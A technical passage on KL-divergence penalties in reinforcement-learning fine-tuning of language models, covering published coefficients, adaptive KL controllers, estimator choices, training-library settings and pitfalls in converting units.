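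With the usual penalty, a policy can bring its KL to zero at any response length by matching the reference model. In Tao and colleagues' method, the hint contains information that the ordinary prompt lacks, so some difference usually remains at each token, as it does when a small student can't match its teacher. Shorter responses reduce the total difference because they have fewer tokens.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which has a separate effect. Training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, as in the earlier example, and also encourages each token of a long right answer less. Dr. GRPO (2025) removes this effect by dropping the division.

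The division therefore tends to lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, even when $\beta$ is zero. A KL sum in the reward penalizes longer answers, right or wrong, in proportion to $\beta$. Researchers could separate the two effects by training with and without the division at $\beta = 0$, then adding the KL term while tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Tao and colleagues used GRPO for both their method and their baseline, so the division alone can't explain the difference in answer length, although it may have affected both.

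## What published training recipes and code do

Papers and code repositories show which KL penalties developers have used. They are weak evidence of which penalties work, because teams copy each other's settings and rarely vary the penalty alone. The calculation described in a paper may also differ from the one in its code. Closed labs publish few of these settings for their current models, so most of what is known is about open models and older research.

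### The first penalties on sequence models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. Their recurrent networks wrote melodies, or strings of characters that encode molecules. A network first learned from existing examples. A frozen copy then served as the prior $p$, and another copy, the policy $q$, learned to maximize

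$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Multiplying this by $c$ gives the regularized objective with $\beta = c$. The per-token penalty is the same log-ratio that PPO programs use.

Jaques and colleagues hand-wrote some of their rewards from rules of music theory, which they did not trust to capture everything that makes a melody good. They also tried a simpler reward that adds $\log p$ for each token without subtracting $\log q$. This reward has no entropy bonus, so its best policy is deterministic and always chooses the token with the highest value.

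They trained with variants of Q-learning, in which the network learns a value for each possible next token. In one variant, G-learning, the policy multiplies each token's prior probability by $e^G$ and rescales. If the reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the optimal $G$ is the soft value after that token, divided by $\beta$, which gives the next-token formula for the tilted distribution.

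### A controller for the KL divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

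If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 6.6, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so halving $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps.

The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations, 10 for positive ones, and 8 in a test where a sentiment classifier stood in for the human labellers. Over 24 tokens, the targets of 6 and 10 nats average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The developer sets the KL target, and the controller adjusts $\beta$ during training to reach it.

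Ziegler and colleagues also compared the tilted distribution with policies trained on the classifier's reward. They estimated the highest possible reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policies earned much less reward than this optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. A published $\beta$ or KL therefore doesn't show how close a policy came to the tilted distribution.

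### Published coefficients

Later projects often fixed $\beta$ in advance. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers chose it ad hoc to reach a KL range they considered reasonable, which the controller does automatically. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used human ratings to compare coefficients for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained to follow instructions in this way. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, even though training also included ordinary pretraining text.

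*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, gives a smaller KL coefficient for the larger models. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an initial coefficient and a target KL, which suggests that a controller adjusts the coefficient during training.

| Recipe | Task and response length | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
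| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations of 24 tokens | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of up to 75 tokens | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit posts |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries under 48 tokens | 0.05 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Book summaries | 0.02 in most runs |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Following instructions | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
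| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Chat | 0.01 |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion parameters | Chat | 0.005 |
| *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* | Explanations of up to 200 tokens | Starts at 0.5, with a target KL of 3 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but the rewards have different units. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses, so at $\beta = 0.03$ one standard deviation of reward offsets 33 nats. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward is a log-odds score, so a summary that scores one unit higher has 2.7 times the odds of being preferred. At $\beta = 0.05$, that unit offsets 20 nats. The *Llama 2* team whitened its reward, partly to balance it against the penalty. Whitening normally means scaling to mean 0 and variance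 1. At $\beta = 0.005$, one unit of the whitened reward offsets 200 nats.

Even when coefficients are in the same units, the best value depends on how reliable the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model fell sharply as $\beta$ shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance was less sensitive to $\beta$ and peaked at a smaller value.

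The best $\beta$ also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the score was highest at the smallest $\beta$. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval is likely to share their biases. Tuning $\beta$ on AlpacaEval alone would lead to a weaker penalty than the other tests support.

Stopping training early also limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, so two recipes with the same $\beta$ can end at very different KL divergences. *Llama 2* reports training for 200 to 400 iterations and using held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

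The medical recipe samples at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9 and a penalty on repeated words. Unless the program accounts for these settings when computing its log-ratios, the number it compares with the target of 3 is not the sampler's KL from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem for temperature by dividing the reference model's logits by the temperature before training and sampling at temperature 1, so the log-ratios described the distribution they sampled from.

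### Reward and the square root of KL

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that reward is approximately linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL is measured from the initial policy and estimated on the trained policy's samples. For a small change in the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change and KL grows with its square, which produces this linear relationship. The Anthropic team concluded that most of its training stayed within the range of small changes, and guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL.

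For normally distributed rewards, a policy can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. The tilted distribution reaches this maximum. This bound fails for heavy-tailed rewards, where a policy can gain a large reward with almost no KL.

### Resetting the reference model

A recipe's $\beta$ means little if the reference model changes during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the reinforcement-learning phase as its reference. If a team repeats that phase and makes a new copy each time, the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model.

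Suppose the reward stays the same and each phase reaches its optimum. The first phase ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. With this policy as the new reference, the next phase multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $m$ phases,

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{m\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training for $m$ phases with coefficient $\beta$ therefore has the same result as training once with $\beta/m$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of BD rises from 5% to 28% after one phase, 74% after two and 96% after three. Jaques and colleagues mention an older method, $\Psi$-learning, that replaces the prior at every iteration. Each step is conservative, but the method still solves the original problem without a lasting penalty, which agrees with the formula for large $m$.

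*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model between phases and penalizes the KL from the previous phase's policy. The paper acknowledges that this penalty effectively weakens the regularization, which could by itself have raised the reward. To test this, the researchers ran PPO with the new KL term but the old reward model, and separately tuned $\beta$ for ordinary PPO. Tuning improved PPO's gold reward, but not to the level of the full method.

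Resets can also be deliberate. Shah and colleagues cite Bartoldson and colleagues (2025), who report that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty when training uses older samples.

### From the reward to the loss

The standard PPO recipe includes the KL penalty in the reward, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which doesn't suit a penalty that varies by token, so *DeepSeekMath* moved the penalty to the loss. Shah and colleagues credit the same paper with the switch from the $k_1$ estimator to $k_3$. *DeepSeek-R1* kept both changes.

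The older placement remains in use with PPO. For example, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) puts the penalty in the reward for its PPO runs. A comparison between PPO and GRPO may therefore also compare two penalties with different gradients.

| Recipe | Penalty | Reason or reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | In the reward | More stable training and less exploitation of the reward model |
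| *DeepSeekMath* | $k_3$ in the loss | Simpler advantage calculation |
| DAPO | None | More exploration and less memory |
| *AgentMath* | None | More exploration |
| *ReToolSQL* | Small, early in training | Slower loss of entropy |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | $k_3$ times an importance ratio | Unbiased estimate |

#### Reasons for removing the penalty

Shah and colleagues attribute two arguments to the papers that drop the KL penalty, such as DAPO's: the policy can explore further from the reference model, and the program uses less memory. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the program also has to run every response through it. The memory argument is weaker when training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, because the program can switch them off to recover the original model's probabilities without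 storing another copy.

Removing the penalty also makes more sense when the reward is checkable, because there are no learned errors to exploit. A separate reason to keep the penalty is stability. In a blog post on the three estimators, Hu (2025) describes it as the usual way to constrain learning and make training more stable, except in methods like DAPO.

Vassoyan and colleagues (2025), cited by Shah and colleagues, propose a compromise that drops the penalty only on "critical tokens" to encourage exploration. If these are the few positions that produced most of the accuracy gain in *Sparse but Critical*, the remaining penalty applies mainly where the policy would hardly have moved anyway, so it does little to limit the total KL.

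#### The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2*

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps a penalty but multiplies $k_3$ by the importance ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. It calls the result unbiased, which is true for the per-token KL at the prefixes in the batch but not for the KL over whole responses. If the code differentiates the ratio, the penalty's expected gradient at each prefix is that of the reverse KL instead of the forward KL.

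The correction also prevents very large updates. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.5, the sampling policy gave it 0.01, and the current policy gives it 0.001. Without the correction, using $k_3$ in the loss multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by $1 - 500 = -499$. With the correction, the multiplier is $0.1 \times \log 0.002 \approx -0.62$. As the current probability falls further, the uncorrected multiplier grows without limit, while the corrected one approaches zero. An improvement in training could therefore come from the smaller multiplier as well as from the change in the direction of the KL.

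### Training libraries

Tang and Munos examined how open-source projects compute the penalty. They cite TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used training libraries, as examples of code that estimates the KL for each token and differentiates that estimate as a loss. They found the same design in the pseudocode for GRPO and in later papers that borrowed from it. They do not identify code versions, so their account may not match the current releases. One of their lists of such code also cites Ziegler and colleagues, though that paper describes the penalty as part of the reward.

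Other libraries let the user choose. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

The same estimator is called "kl" in verl and "k1" in the other two libraries. A paper that reports only its library and $\beta$ leaves out the estimator and the placement of the KL penalty, both of which affect the gradient.

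The library version also matters. Shah and colleagues used a fourth library, Prime-RL, for their runs on older samples, and report that it seems to have since removed its KL loss. Someone who repeats an old recipe with a newer version could end up training without the penalty.

The function *k3_kl_token_estimate* in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, returns a $k_3$ value for each token. The user decides which tokens to include and whether to sum or average their values. TorchRL's GRPO and supervised fine-tuning losses use the same formula.

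According to the PyTorch documentation, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution in the formula's denominator, which is the policy in reinforcement fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens usually come from a dataset instead, so the result does not estimate the KL in either direction, though it is still never negative. The documentation covers this bias in the estimate's value but does not discuss its gradient.

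### Converting coefficients and logged KL values

The table shows how much it matters when a paper reports $\beta = 0.04$ and a KL of 0.01 without saying whether the program sums or averages over tokens. In the rows for an averaged penalty, only the penalty is divided by length, whereas GRPO divides the reward too.

| Quantity | 200 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward given up per nat of total KL, if the penalty is a sum | 0.04 | 0.04 |
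| Reward given up per nat of total KL, if the penalty is an average | 0.0002 | 0.000005 |
| KL per token, if the logged 0.01 is a sum | 0.00005 nats | 0.00000125 nats |
| Total KL, if the logged 0.01 is an average | 2 nats | 80 nats |

By the best-of-$n$ formula, 2 nats correspond to choosing the best of about 19 responses, and 80 nats to choosing the best of about $10^{35}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, a summed penalty on 80 nats is 3.2, more than three times the reward for a correct answer. Averaged over the response's 8,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.0004. To match the summed penalty, an averaged one would need a coefficient of 8 at 200 tokens and 320 at 8,000.

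Converting a logged per-token average to a per-response total also requires knowing how the program averaged. For example, if a batch has one 200-token response whose log-ratios sum to 4 nats and one 8,000-token response whose log-ratios sum to 8 nats, the mean total is 6 nats. Dividing all 12 nats by all 8,200 tokens gives 0.00146 nats per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 4,100 tokens recovers the 6 nats. Averaging within each response first gives 0.02 and 0.001 nats per token, with a mean of 0.0105. Multiplying that mean by the mean length gives 43 nats, about seven times the correct value.

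A mistake in units is more serious when a controller adjusts $\beta$. Suppose the target is 6 nats per response, but the program supplies the average KL per token, which stays near 0.01. Because this value is far below the target, the controller lowers $\beta$ by 2% at every step, as if the policy were much too close to the reference model. After 350 steps, $\beta$ is less than a thousandth of its starting value, and the penalty has almost disappeared.
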